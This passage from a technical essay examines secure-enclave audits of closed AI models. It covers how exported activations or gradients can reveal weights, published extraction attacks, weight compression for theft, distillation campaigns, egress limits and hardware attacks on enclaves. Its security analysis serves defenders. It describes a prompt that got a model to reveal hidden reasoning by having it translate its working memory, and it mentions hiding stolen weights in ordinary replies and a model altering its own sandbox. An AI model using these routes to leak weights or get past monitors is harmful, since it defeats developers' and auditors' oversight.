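The times in seconds appear to be for a different model, which McCann-Sayles and Verma do not name. For GLM-5.1, they separately report 6.7 per cent with CUDA Graphs and 33.4 per cent with vLLM-Lens. The 38 per cent at the top of their range matches the unnamed model, so about a third is the better estimate for GLM-5.1.

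In these timings, losing the graphs added much more time than the encryption did. With confidential computing off, moving from ordinary vLLM to vLLM-Lens raised the time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, a factor of about three and a half. Turning confidential computing on then added 38 per cent. The hooks added almost no time, since vLLM in eager mode took 1.589 seconds without them.

Batch size probably explains much of the gap between the table's figures and AISI's finding that vLLM-Lens is only about 20 per cent slower than plain vLLM. The main processor takes about as long to send an operation for one request as for a hundred, so the delay matters less when the batch is full. AISI had the model write 1,000 replies, whereas a half-second run was presumably much smaller. An auditor who tests many conversations together may lose far less time than the table suggests.

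The slowdown from encryption also depends on how busy the chips are. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that confidential computing reduced the output of a single H200 by 35 to 63 per cent in ordinary serving, with a smaller loss for larger batches and longer inputs. On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, changes to software and settings remove most of the slowdown, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The figure of 5 to 7 per cent is thus plausible for a very large model on a well-configured server, but other set-ups can lose much more. When a model needs several machines, the links between the machines need encryption too. *Double Blind Evals* leaves such clusters to future work.

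Tools can also keep the graphs. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest using eager mode only for the layers with hooks. Other developers have included the copying step in the recording. In *Language Model Security Modules*, an instruction copies the activations to a fixed place in the chip's memory and writes the current step number to another. Both are ordinary chip operations, so every replay repeats them. If the copying fails, the system withholds the reply. IBM's plug-in for vLLM now takes a similar approach, and Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *vLLM Hook v1* that reading and steering activations slows text generation only slightly. If these methods work as well inside an enclave, most of the 33 per cent overhead should disappear.

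Recording tools built on vLLM suit an auditor who already knows which parts of the model to examine. The server has to set up the copying before it makes the recording, so an auditor who later needs a different part of the model might have to record again. Ko and colleagues advise users to find the important layers by studying the model outside vLLM first, and then to list them in the server's configuration file. Anyone can do that with an open-weight model. With a closed model, the auditor would need slower, more flexible access to explore it first, or would have to ask the developer which layers to read.

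## How activations and gradients can reveal weights

An auditor who explores a closed model will want to read activations at many points and perhaps compute gradients. Each result gives an equation involving the model's weights. With enough equations, the auditor, or a thief who stole the auditor's files, could solve for the weights. The number needed depends mainly on where in the model the activations and gradients come from.

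### One linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W to give its output y, so y = Wx. The toy layer with the weights 3, −1, 1 and 1 turned the input (1, 2) into (1, 3). An outsider who doesn't know the first unit's weights, a and b, can conclude from this that a + 2b = 1, but many pairs of numbers satisfy that equation. The input (1, 0) gives the output (3, 1), so a = 3 and therefore b = −1. The same two inputs also give the second unit's weights. The input (2, 4) would have added no information to the first equation, because it is just twice (1, 2).

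A layer with n inputs needs n such pairs with linearly independent input vectors. If the attacker puts the input vectors side by side in a matrix X and the corresponding outputs in a matrix Y, then Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹.

The largest matrices inside the layers of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B connect 8,192 numbers to 28,672. Each has about 235 million weights, or 470 MB at two bytes per weight. To recover one of these matrices, an auditor would need its input and output activations for 8,192 tokens, about a dozen pages of text. Each token yields 8,192 + 28,672 = 36,864 numbers, so the export is 302 million numbers, or 604 MB. That is larger than the matrix, so stealing it this way saves no bandwidth. Still, a host that refused requests for weights but freely returned activations would in effect have released the matrix.

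In practice the attacker needs more data than the minimum, because computers round activations and the similarity among many activations magnifies the rounding errors. But developers often store a finished model's weights in only 4 or 8 bits, in which case the attacker can round a close enough estimate to the exact value.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, carried out such an attack on two small open models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. They studied encrypted services in which the customer's computer does the nonlinear steps because these are slow under encryption. The customer therefore receives the activations on both sides of each linear layer. To guard against attacks, the designers of these services shuffled every list of activations into a random order, since even a list of 100 numbers has more possible orders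 than anyone could try.

Li and colleagues got around this by sending the same prompt repeatedly. Rounding errors made each list slightly different, but every activation kept nearly the same value. This let them match the numbers across lists, put the lists in a common order and solve for the weights. The rows and columns of the recovered weights were still in an unknown order, but the rearranged network produced the same outputs as the original.

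The attack took about 33,000 queries for Pythia-70m and 49,000 for GPT-2, which would cost about a dollar at commercial prices. The GPT-2 copy initially had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 47.92, compared with 21.11 for the original. At most six minutes of further training brought it down to 21.15. Li and colleagues warn that accuracy falls as models grow, so their result may not carry over to a model thousands of times larger. However, an auditor would usually receive unshuffled activations from varied texts, and recovering weights from these is easier than from thousands of nearly identical ones.

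### The last layer of production models

Even an interface that returns no activations can leak part of a model. A language model's last step is a linear layer that turns the final activations into a logit for every token in its vocabulary. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this structure to find the hidden size of closed models, which is the number of activations each layer passes to the next for each token.

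Suppose a model has two final activations and a vocabulary of three tokens. Each output is a list of three logits, but all the outputs lie on one plane because they depend on only two activations. An attacker who collects enough outputs can see that they fill only two dimensions. For a real model, the attacker collects several thousand outputs and counts the dimensions in the same way.

The commercial services returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, not full lists of logits, and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues raised four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token, and repeated this until they had covered the whole vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed all the sizes they found.

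| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They recovered only the product of the layer's weights and a matrix they could not determine, because they never saw the layer's input activations. An auditor who could read the final activations as well as the logits would have the inputs and outputs of a linear layer and could solve for the weights themselves. The auditor could also find the hidden size by counting the numbers in a single activation vector.

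After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google made changes to their services that blocked the attack or made it more expensive. Among other changes, the researchers suggested refusing requests that both adjust scores and ask for log-probabilities, which makes the attack cost about ten times as much. Such restrictions also take something away from customers, some of whom adjust scores for legitimate reasons, such as keeping a model's output to a fixed format.

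### Readings with a nonlinear block between them

A host might let auditors read only the residual stream, as vLLM-Lens does. The model does a whole block of computation between the readings after layers 39 and 40. Attention mixes information from different tokens, normalisation rescales the activations, and the feed-forward part passes thousands of numbers the auditor cannot see through a nonlinear function. No single matrix connects the two readings, so the auditor cannot solve for the weights as before. Even a simple nonlinear step can destroy information. If the toy layer replaced negative results with zero, an auditor who read a zero would know only that the original result was zero or less.

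This makes recovery harder, but nobody has proved it impossible. An attacker who knows the architecture can guess the weights, compute the block's resulting output, compare it with the real readings and adjust the guess. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows when an outsider can recover the weights of attention from its outputs, though in a simplified setting that the paper describes as having no immediate implications.

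Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) went further in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*. They built complete blocks with random weights and recovered those weights from the output for the last token alone. They first used input sequences that exposed the combined effect of all the attention heads (the parts of attention that work in parallel), which let them isolate and recover the feed-forward part. They then separated the heads and adjusted all the weights together to fit the recorded outputs. All 72 runs succeeded. The largest blocks had about a million weights, and even when these blocks computed in a coarse 16-bit format, the copies' outputs differed from the originals' by less than 1 per cent.

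A block of Llama 3.3 70B has more than 800 million weights. The test blocks also had no information about token order, and the attackers could feed in any list of numbers instead of text. An audit interface might provide that last advantage, because an auditor who can replace activations can put any vector into a chosen block and read the output. This is close to what Zheng and colleagues assumed. An auditor who can only send text has much less control over what enters the block. A host could therefore reasonably treat replacing activations as riskier than reading them, and limit steering to a small set of vectors.

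Zheng and colleagues also describe a November 2026 attack by Xiaoen Lin and colleagues that recovered small synthetic models with several layers. The attack used the final activations for every token and arithmetic far more precise than production servers use.

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why earlier methods of copying whole networks failed on production language models. These models take tokens rather than continuous values as input, use different nonlinear functions, contain components such as attention and normalisation, return results of limited precision, and are far larger. Zheng and colleagues have since addressed the nonlinear functions, components and precision on a small scale, and an interface that let users replace activations would remove the restriction to tokens. The main remaining obstacles are size and the difficulty of working through many layers at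 once.

### Gradients

A gradient calculation uses the same weights in the opposite direction. If g is the list of gradients at a linear layer's output, the gradients at its input are Wᵀg, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. In the toy model, the gradients at the output were 2 and −1, so the first input's gradient is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5 and the second's is −1 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = −3. An auditor who has the input and output gradients can solve for the weights much as before, but needs as many independent pairs of these lists as the layer has outputs. The large Llama matrix would require 28,672 pairs of gradient lists, compared with 8,192 pairs of activation lists.

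An auditor who can choose which score to differentiate can read the weights directly. If the score is the first unit's own result, its gradients with respect to the two inputs are 3 and −1, which are that unit's weights. Repeating this for each of the 28,672 units would reveal the whole Llama matrix without solving any equations.

Gradients with respect to the weights reveal the weights less directly. In a linear layer, each one is an input activation times an output gradient, so the weight does not appear in the product. But a full set is a very large export, with one number for every weight in the model, and the activations in it could expose the text the model was processing.

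Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) examined this risk in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, when researchers were proposing gradients as a way to explain automated decisions to the public. One gradient reveals the weights of a linear model, as it does for the single unit. The paper also describes a method for reconstructing networks with one hidden layer whose units replace negative results with zero. For h units, the method needs a number of queries roughly proportional to h log h.

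Their method looks for inputs where a unit switches off. With that zero step added, both toy units are still positive at the input (1, 2), and the gradients are 5 and −3. At (1, 4), the first unit computes −1, which becomes zero, and the gradients change to −1 and −1. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (6, −2), which is the first unit's weights multiplied by 2, the weight the score gives that unit. The researchers could search along a line for each jump in the gradients and recover one unit at a time, then work out the signs.

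They also trained copies of image classifiers to match the originals' gradients. One copy of a digit classifier reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the classifier's answers. For two larger networks that classified photographs, using gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. All these classifiers were tiny by current standards, and a copy could match their accuracy without having the same weights, so the experiments are not evidence that a few gradients would expose a large language model.

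Counting queries makes gradients look more powerful than they are. One gradient for a digit image contains 784 numbers, and for a linear model it replaces 784 single answers. A host that limits requests would have to count each gradient as hundreds or thousands of ordinary answers, whereas a limit on data volume would account for the difference automatically.

### Limits on what may leave

A volume limit is useful because it does not depend on the attack method. An attacker with no other information cannot determine a trillion independent weights from a million numbers of the same precision.

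Consider a model with 744 billion weights, as many as GLM-5.1, stored at one byte each. They take up 744 GB. If the model has 80 layers with 8,192 activations per token, a full record of its residual stream takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 1.3 MB, for every token. After about 570,000 tokens, roughly the length of four novels, the record is as large as the weights. The exports an auditor might ask for vary enormously:

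| What leaves the host | Volume | Share of the 744 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 probe scores at four bytes each | 40 KB | Less than 0.00001% |
| One layer's activations for the last token of 2,000 conversations | 33 MB | 0.004% |
| One layer's activations for all 1,000 tokens of each conversation | 33 GB | 4% |
| All 80 layers for the same tokens | 2.6 TB | 350% |

However, the size of the stored model is too generous a limit. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that companies compress models only as far as they can while still running them efficiently, but a thief can compress them much further and repair the damage later. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained it on a billion tokens, after which its accuracy on a general-knowledge test was only 1.6 per cent below the original's.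 They estimate that models can be compressed 16 to 100 times with little loss. They suggest that Llama 3 70B might shrink 160 times, though for that model they measured how well the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well it performed.

Compressing 744 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, by a factor of 16 would reduce them to 93 GB, and a factor of 100 would reduce them to 15 GB. Compression would also undermine the daily cap that Bau proposed for a shared facility, because the time needed to copy a model would fall from 200 days to 12.5 days at a factor of 16 and 2 days at a factor of 100.

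Someone who exports activations and solves for the weights on their own machines cannot compress the weights before the export. But an auditor whose code runs on the host's machines might solve for the weights there and export only a compressed copy. A volume limit therefore works best when the host also controls what code may run. A limit well below 15 GB would stop a heavily compressed copy, but it would also stop the 33 GB export in the table, which is an ordinary request for a researcher who wants to train a sparse autoencoder.

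The egress pipeline in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* would have to choose among several such controls, or combine them:

| Defence | What an attacker might still get | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Return only averages or probe scores | A few equations per run | Free exploration, and a direct way to see why a probe fails |
| Cap the volume of exports | Part of the model, or a compressed copy if the cap is high | Large sets of activations, unless the host offers to train tools on its own machines |
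| Approve code, or allow only listed operations | The result of several requests that each look harmless | Time, unusual methods and the secrecy of the test |
| Add noise or round the results | Whatever remains after averaging many results | Faint signals |
| Limit the number of requests | One layer, if the limit leaves room for normal research | Repeated runs and large test sets |

Averaging alone does not prevent an attacker from recovering the weights. If y = Wx for every token, then the average y for any group of tokens is W times the average x. An attacker who obtained averages for 8,192 suitably different groups could solve for W just as they could from single readings. Similarly, Milli and colleagues found that averaging each gradient over slightly altered versions of an image made practically no difference to their copies of the model. The protection comes from the small number of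 averages a host normally returns.

Probe scores are much safer to release than raw activations. Each score is a weighted sum of activations, so it gives at most one equation about the weights, and 10,000 scores leave nearly all of the 235 million weights in a single large matrix undetermined. A malicious auditor might submit a fake probe that encodes parts of the weights in its scores, but each run outputs only 40 KB, so exporting 93 GB of weights would take more than two million runs.

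*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a defence against a similar trick, in which an intruder hides the weights in a model's ordinary replies. The scheme checks replies for hidden messages and cuts the leak to 0.5 per cent or less, so a theft that would have taken two days takes more than a year. According to the paper, the scheme detects only hidden messages and is not a sufficient defence on its own. A host could check probes in a similar way by recomputing a sample of the scores with its own code.

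Noise is a weaker defence. If the host adds fresh random noise to each result, an attacker can cut the noise to a tenth by repeating a request 100 times and averaging the results. Rounding did not stop Zheng and colleagues, and Li and colleagues sometimes got better results at lower precision because the larger errors gave them more varied data. Carlini and colleagues believe enough noise would defeat their attack but could make the outputs less useful. Noise would harm an audit most where the signal is already weak, as with a faint sign that the model has recognised a test.

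Limits on requests would hinder honest auditors before they stopped a thief, because the activations for 8,192 tokens are enough to solve for a large matrix and most serious experiments use far more text than that. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers on a public service can spread their requests over many accounts. This should be less of a problem in an audit, where the host knows every user by name. But two auditors could still pool their results, or one could read a layer's input one day and its output for the same text the next. The host would need a running record of all the data it has released from each model. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected and which operations they ran, which a host could also use for this purpose.

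### Copies that only behave like the original

A competitor may not need a model's weights, because it can train its own model on that model's answers until the two behave alike. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

A full record of the activations for a billion tokens would take 1.3 million GB, but the text itself takes only about 4 GB at four bytes per token, about half a per cent of the 744 GB of weights. A volume limit that stops someone from copying the weights could therefore still let them copy plenty of text for distillation.

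Distillation already happens on a large scale without access to internals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, including 151 million between May and July 2026 in a campaign it attributes to Alibaba, according to a Ukrainian news article by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation that some of these requests go through cloud providers, so hosts already have to deal with the problem.

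An auditor who sees only the replies any customer could buy adds little to this risk. But audits can produce better training material than the public service does. Anthropic normally shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, and Сизов describes how one attacker got the model to reveal the original reasoning by asking it to translate its working memory into Japanese. Auditors receive the written reasoning even at the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels. If they also receive the probability of every possible token, a model trained on their records can learn from the alternatives as well as the chosen token. A version of the audited model that does not refuse harmful requests could pass on knowledge that the public version withholds.

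Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the originals. Carlini and colleagues left open whether partial theft of the weights is more dangerous than distillation. A thief could also do both. The stolen GPT-2 performed poorly until Li and colleagues trained it a little further, after which it predicted text almost as well as the original. Errors in recovered weights may therefore give a developer only limited protection, because a thief could use the original model's answers to correct them.

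Request limits are more useful here than for protecting a single layer. AISI needed only 371 conversations to test its lie-detection probes on two very large models, while the campaigns Anthropic described used millions of exchanges. A host could allow an auditor tens of thousands of conversations and stay far below that scale, though a few well-chosen examples might be enough to transfer a narrow skill. The host could also keep the transcripts on its own machines and compare the auditor's prompts with the agreed test plan, while the contract forbids training any model on the results.

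## Whether secure enclaves can keep out the auditor and the host

The host ordinarily controls the software that enforces limits on what an auditor may export. A secure enclave lets the developer and the auditor check which software the host's machine is running before they send it any secrets. This protects the developer well against an auditor who wants the weights. It also protects both of them against the host's curious employees and administrative tools, but much less against a host that is willing to tamper with its own servers.

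### An audit inside an enclave, step by step

Consider again the auditor who wants to train a lie-detection probe on a closed model. The developer wants to hide the weights from the auditor, the auditor wants to hide the 2,000 conversations from the developer, and neither wants the host to read anything. *Double Blind Evals* and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describe how to run a model under such conditions. Applied to the probe, the procedure would go roughly like this:

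1. The developer and the auditor agree on the code. It will run each conversation through the model, read layer 40, train the probe and return its accuracy.
2. The host starts the enclave. As the machine boots, each layer of software takes a hash of the next one before handing over control. These hashes, called measurements, cover everything from the firmware to the audit code.
3. The processor signs the measurements with a private key, which it derives from secrets that the manufacturer built into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can confirm that a genuine chip made the signature.
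4. The developer and the auditor each compare the measurements in this attestation with those of the code they agreed on. Each also supplies a random number that the attestation must contain, so that the host cannot send them an old one.
5. Each party releases a decryption key. The weights and conversations are already on the host's disks in encrypted form. The attestation includes a temporary public key that the enclave has just created. The developer's key server uses it to encrypt the key to the weights, so that only this enclave can recover that key. The auditor does the same with the key to the conversations.
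6. The enclave decrypts the weights and conversations, runs the code, sends the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The processor encrypts everything the enclave keeps in main memory, using a key that exists only until the enclave stops, so the host's operating system and hypervisor cannot read that memory. The hardware also disables debugging features that record what a program is doing, and reading activations is one form of such recording. Nobody can attach interpretability tools from outside once the enclave is running, so the tools have to be part of the approved code. If the auditor sees the first result and wants to try layer 41, the code must already allow a choice of layers. Otherwise, both parties have to approve a new version.

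The first step is difficult when the code is secret. A developer's serving code reveals the model's architecture, and an auditor's grading code may reveal what the auditor is testing for. *Double Blind Evals* proposes letting each side black out passages of its code. Any program that runs a model consists of elementary operations that are not secret, such as adding two tables of numbers. Software in the enclave can confirm that a blacked-out passage calls only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data over the network. The auditor can then accept the blacked-out code without reading it, knowing that it cannot send the test questions to the developer.

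The same technique reassures a developer less about the auditor's code. Blacked-out calculations cannot open a network connection, but their result leaves the enclave in the last step, so the parties still need to limit what the result may contain.

### What the parties still have to trust

The paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs covers customers' ordinary use of a model. It mentions interpretability research as another possible use of confidential computing but does not examine it. The paper assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host's machines, network and storage, and that the developer, the user and the host treat one another as possible attackers. Under these assumptions, the parties to an audit would rely on the chip, the approved code and the way they store their keys.

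*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the enclaves in AMD's server processors, says users have to trust that AMD put no back door in the silicon, that it keeps its root keys safe, and that the firmware of its security processor has no exploitable flaws. *Double Blind Evals* says a host would have to collude with the manufacturer to read an enclave's data. That is more reassuring when a cloud company rents out a server with an Intel processor than when the host designed the protection itself. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that its users have to trust AWS, which supplied both the machines and the enclave technology. In 2023 the security firm NCC Group reviewed AWS's claims about its staff's access, but AWS would still not need another company's help to break them.

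Attestation shows which code is running, but not that the code is safe. If the approved system allowed remote logins, an administrator could log in after the check and change the program. *Double Blind Evals* gives this example, but also speculates that in future, if a model under test tried to alter its own sandbox, the measurements would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. This looks optimistic, because the enclave would have to keep measuring itself while it ran. A hash taken at the start does not reflect later changes.

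Someone also has to compile the source code into a program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the host does this, the developer cannot rule out that the host has added a function that leaks the weights. If the developer does it, the host and the users cannot rule out a similar leak of their data. The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. The developer and the auditor can then each build the program and compare its hash with the attestation, and one honest person who does this can expose a substituted program.

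The keys that decrypt the weights are easy to mishandle. It is most convenient for the developer to use the host's own key-management service, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this defeats the purpose of the enclave, because the host could bypass the rules for releasing the keys and decrypt the weights without one. A thief who took over the developer's cloud account could do the same by editing the rules. The developer could instead run a key server on its own premises, but it would have to build the server securely, check attestations correctly, and withdraw permission from old enclaves so that an attacker couldn't start a retired version with a known flaw and request the weights.

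An enclave cannot stop the host from switching off the machine. *Double Blind Evals* describes a procedure in which whoever launches the enclave can turn it off at any time. A host that disliked an audit could therefore interrupt it, although both parties would notice.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined ran the first practical trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes it as a test of whether two organisations could agree on a joint computation. Neither organisation risked secrets, because GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's closed models and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. The enclave was on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100.

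Each organisation also published a mock version of its material, with invented contents in the right format. A researcher wrote the test code against the mock versions, and both organisations then reviewed and approved it. The whole process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds for the computer to transfer the material, run the test and return the result. The model's architecture stayed visible. Trask and colleagues suggested that NNsight might let an outsider propose a calculation without learning the architecture. They also warned that in a large cluster of enclaves, the timing of traffic between chips might reveal proprietary information.

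*Attestable Audits*, by four Cambridge researchers, went further in 2025 by automating the proof that an audit had taken place. They put Llama 3.1 8B in an AWS Nitro Enclave and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. Nitro Enclaves had no access to AI chips, so the model ran on an ordinary processor with its weights compressed to 4 bits.

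| | Ordinary processor with enclave | Ordinary processor without enclave | AI chip without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By these figures, using the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using an AI chip. The 21.7 times given in the paper's summary compares an ordinary processor without an enclave to an AI chip, so most of the expense came from doing without an AI chip. Compression and a shorter context probably explain most of the lower accuracy, since the compressed model did about as well outside the enclave. An audit of 2,000 conversations with 300 tokens each would take nearly four days at the enclave's speed and about 50 minutes on the AI chip. The researchers expected a version on AI chips to have a much smaller overhead, and Pour Demain's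 later test on GLM-5.1 did.

The more lasting contribution is the enclave's record of the audit. After the benchmark, the enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score, and publishes it in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave loads the weights, checks that their hash matches the one in the log, and signs each reply. The customer then has evidence that the audited model produced the reply, without having to trust the host.

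Google DeepMind ran the first trial with real secrets on both sides, announced in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model released a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest of its family. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own questions about content harmful in Singapore.

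The model ran on Google Cloud on a single NVIDIA H100 and an Intel processor, and OpenMined's PySyft handled the approvals. Even these details give some information about the model's size. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so if the uncompressed weights fitted on the chip at two bytes each, the model has at most 40 billion weights.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. According to MINT Research's summary of Carly Tryens's account for AVERI, only AVERI decrypted and graded the responses in its run. It then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. AVERI took no payment. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned something about the method from the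 pilot but nothing about Gemini.

*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges that the pilot fell short of its design. Some of the serving code used Google's proprietary routines, and replacing them would have been too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders cannot rebuild the exact operating system that ran in the enclave, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI thus depended on Google for part of the code and for the check on that code, while Google was both the host and the developer under test. *Double Blind Evals* takes its figure of less than 5 per cent for the slowdown from NVIDIA, not from the pilot.

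All these accounts concern prompts and responses. *Double Blind Evals* mentions probing and steering as reasons evaluators sometimes need a model's weights, but it describes no way to read activations or gradients in the enclave. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that AVERI or the Singapore institute saw either. The GLM-5.1 test included internal access, but the model's weights were not secret, so none of these trials combined internal access with secret weights.

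### The host's physical access

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks on secure enclaves. For each, they attached a cheap device to a server in their possession. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the devices for WireTap and Battering RAM at between $50 and $1,000. KU Leuven, some of whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, says that the device for that attack cost less than 50 euros. Earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000, which made such attacks seem unlikely.

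WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on the current type, DDR5, so it affects the Intel and AMD enclaves that confidential AI services depend on. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted the key used to certify attestations from an Intel machine that passed as fully up to date. With that key they could forge an attestation for unprotected software. They also ran AI workloads outside any enclave while passing NVIDIA's check. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that this was possible because NVIDIA's system relies on the processor's enclave to establish trust.

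If an attestation were forged, the developer would see a valid signature with the right measurements in the fifth step and release the key to the weights, and the auditor would release the tests. Anyone in control of the machine could then read both. The attacker would not need to have touched that machine, because a key taken from one server can be used to sign false statements about another.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the research does not change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Chip makers had always excluded physical attacks from the protections they promise for their enclaves. Intel also told the researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Chuang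 and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, and they advise enclave users to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

That advice is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for enclaves, that users need not trust the provider. *Double Blind Evals* still states that a cloud provider could not recover the data by physically inspecting the memory. *Attestable Audits*, published before TEE.fail, also says its design would resist physical attackers. Google's pilot relied on Intel's enclave technology and the 2024 trial on AMD's, and TEE.fail affects both. The enclaves could not have ruled out interference in the trials by Google or Microsoft, though none of this suggests that either company interfered.

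*TEE Anchor* (2026) confirms that a real fix for these attacks requires new hardware. It also notes that a well-guarded data centre resists them better than an ordinary building, because the attacker needs physical access to the server. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists the company that physically hosts the machine among the parties that users must trust.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) weakens the assumption that an attacker needs physical access. It describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from Milan, an older generation of AMD's server processors. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret. A developer can refuse to release weights to Milan machines, but only knows to do so because the researchers published the flaw. Similar problems have turned up repeatedly. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2023 software attack that defeated AMD's protection against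 tampering, and a flaw Google found in 2025 that let an attacker load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors.

Some enclave operators have responded by checking where a machine is. Others are introducing lists of approved processors, so that a key server releases secrets only to particular chips in known data centres. Either measure would stop an outsider who had extracted a key from a second-hand server at home, but not the host, because the approved data centre is the host's own.

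The host is the hardest party to exclude because its staff can open the server. The auditor has no access to the hardware and can send only approved code, and the developer is in the same position unless it owns the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires the attacker to take control of the operating system. That would be a serious obstacle for an outsider who gained physical access to the server, but not for a company that already administers the system.

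Enclaves still help protect against individuals at the host. An engineer who could otherwise read the memory from a desk would have to get into the data centre and tamper with the right server unnoticed. Guards, cameras and a rule that nobody works on a server alone would make that difficult. But the host employs the guards, so these precautions would do little if its management, or a government with power over it, wanted the data.

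The harm from a broken enclave depends on what the host already has. On Bedrock, where AWS already holds a working copy of Claude, a breach would reveal little new about the weights. The auditor has more to lose, since the host would see tests it had never seen before and could fake the result. A developer that had kept a model off the host's machines would also take on a new risk by running it there. An enclave on Azure, for example, would not by itself give Anthropic a strong reason to run its Fable and Mythos models there.

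*Attestable Audits* suggests running the same audit on several kinds of enclave. Someone would then have to break all of them to fake matching results. However, each extra enclave needs its own copy of the weights and the tests, and a thief would have to break only one enclave to steal them. The approach therefore suits an audit of an open-weight model, where the main fear is a false result, better than an audit of a closed one.

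According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the research institute RAND recommends enclaves protected against physical attacks for the models that would be most dangerous if misused. Current server enclaves do not meet that standard by themselves. Until new hardware does, a developer or auditor who distrusts the host could ask for physical safeguards that the host does not control, such as tamper-evident seals on the servers or an observer in the room. These safeguards would be practical for a few machines set aside for audits, but hardly for all the machines that serve customers.

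### Which AI chips support it

An enclave in the main processor is of little use if the weights are readable on the AI chip next to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the protection to that chip. Some AI chips have confidential computing built in. They receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally, switch off their debugging features and sign their own attestations. Other chips lack these features, so the host has to attach them to the processor's enclave and block all other access. Data then travels between the two chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach "is not airtight".

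| Chip | Support for confidential computing |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Built in; used in the 2024 trial and the Gemini pilot |
| NVIDIA H200 | Built in; used for the GLM-5.1 test |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Built in, with a small slowdown on well-configured servers |
| Google TPU | Not yet available in October 2025, according to a workshop that elsiejang1 attended |
| Amazon Trainium | No built-in support described in the trials or by Pattern Labs and Anthropic |

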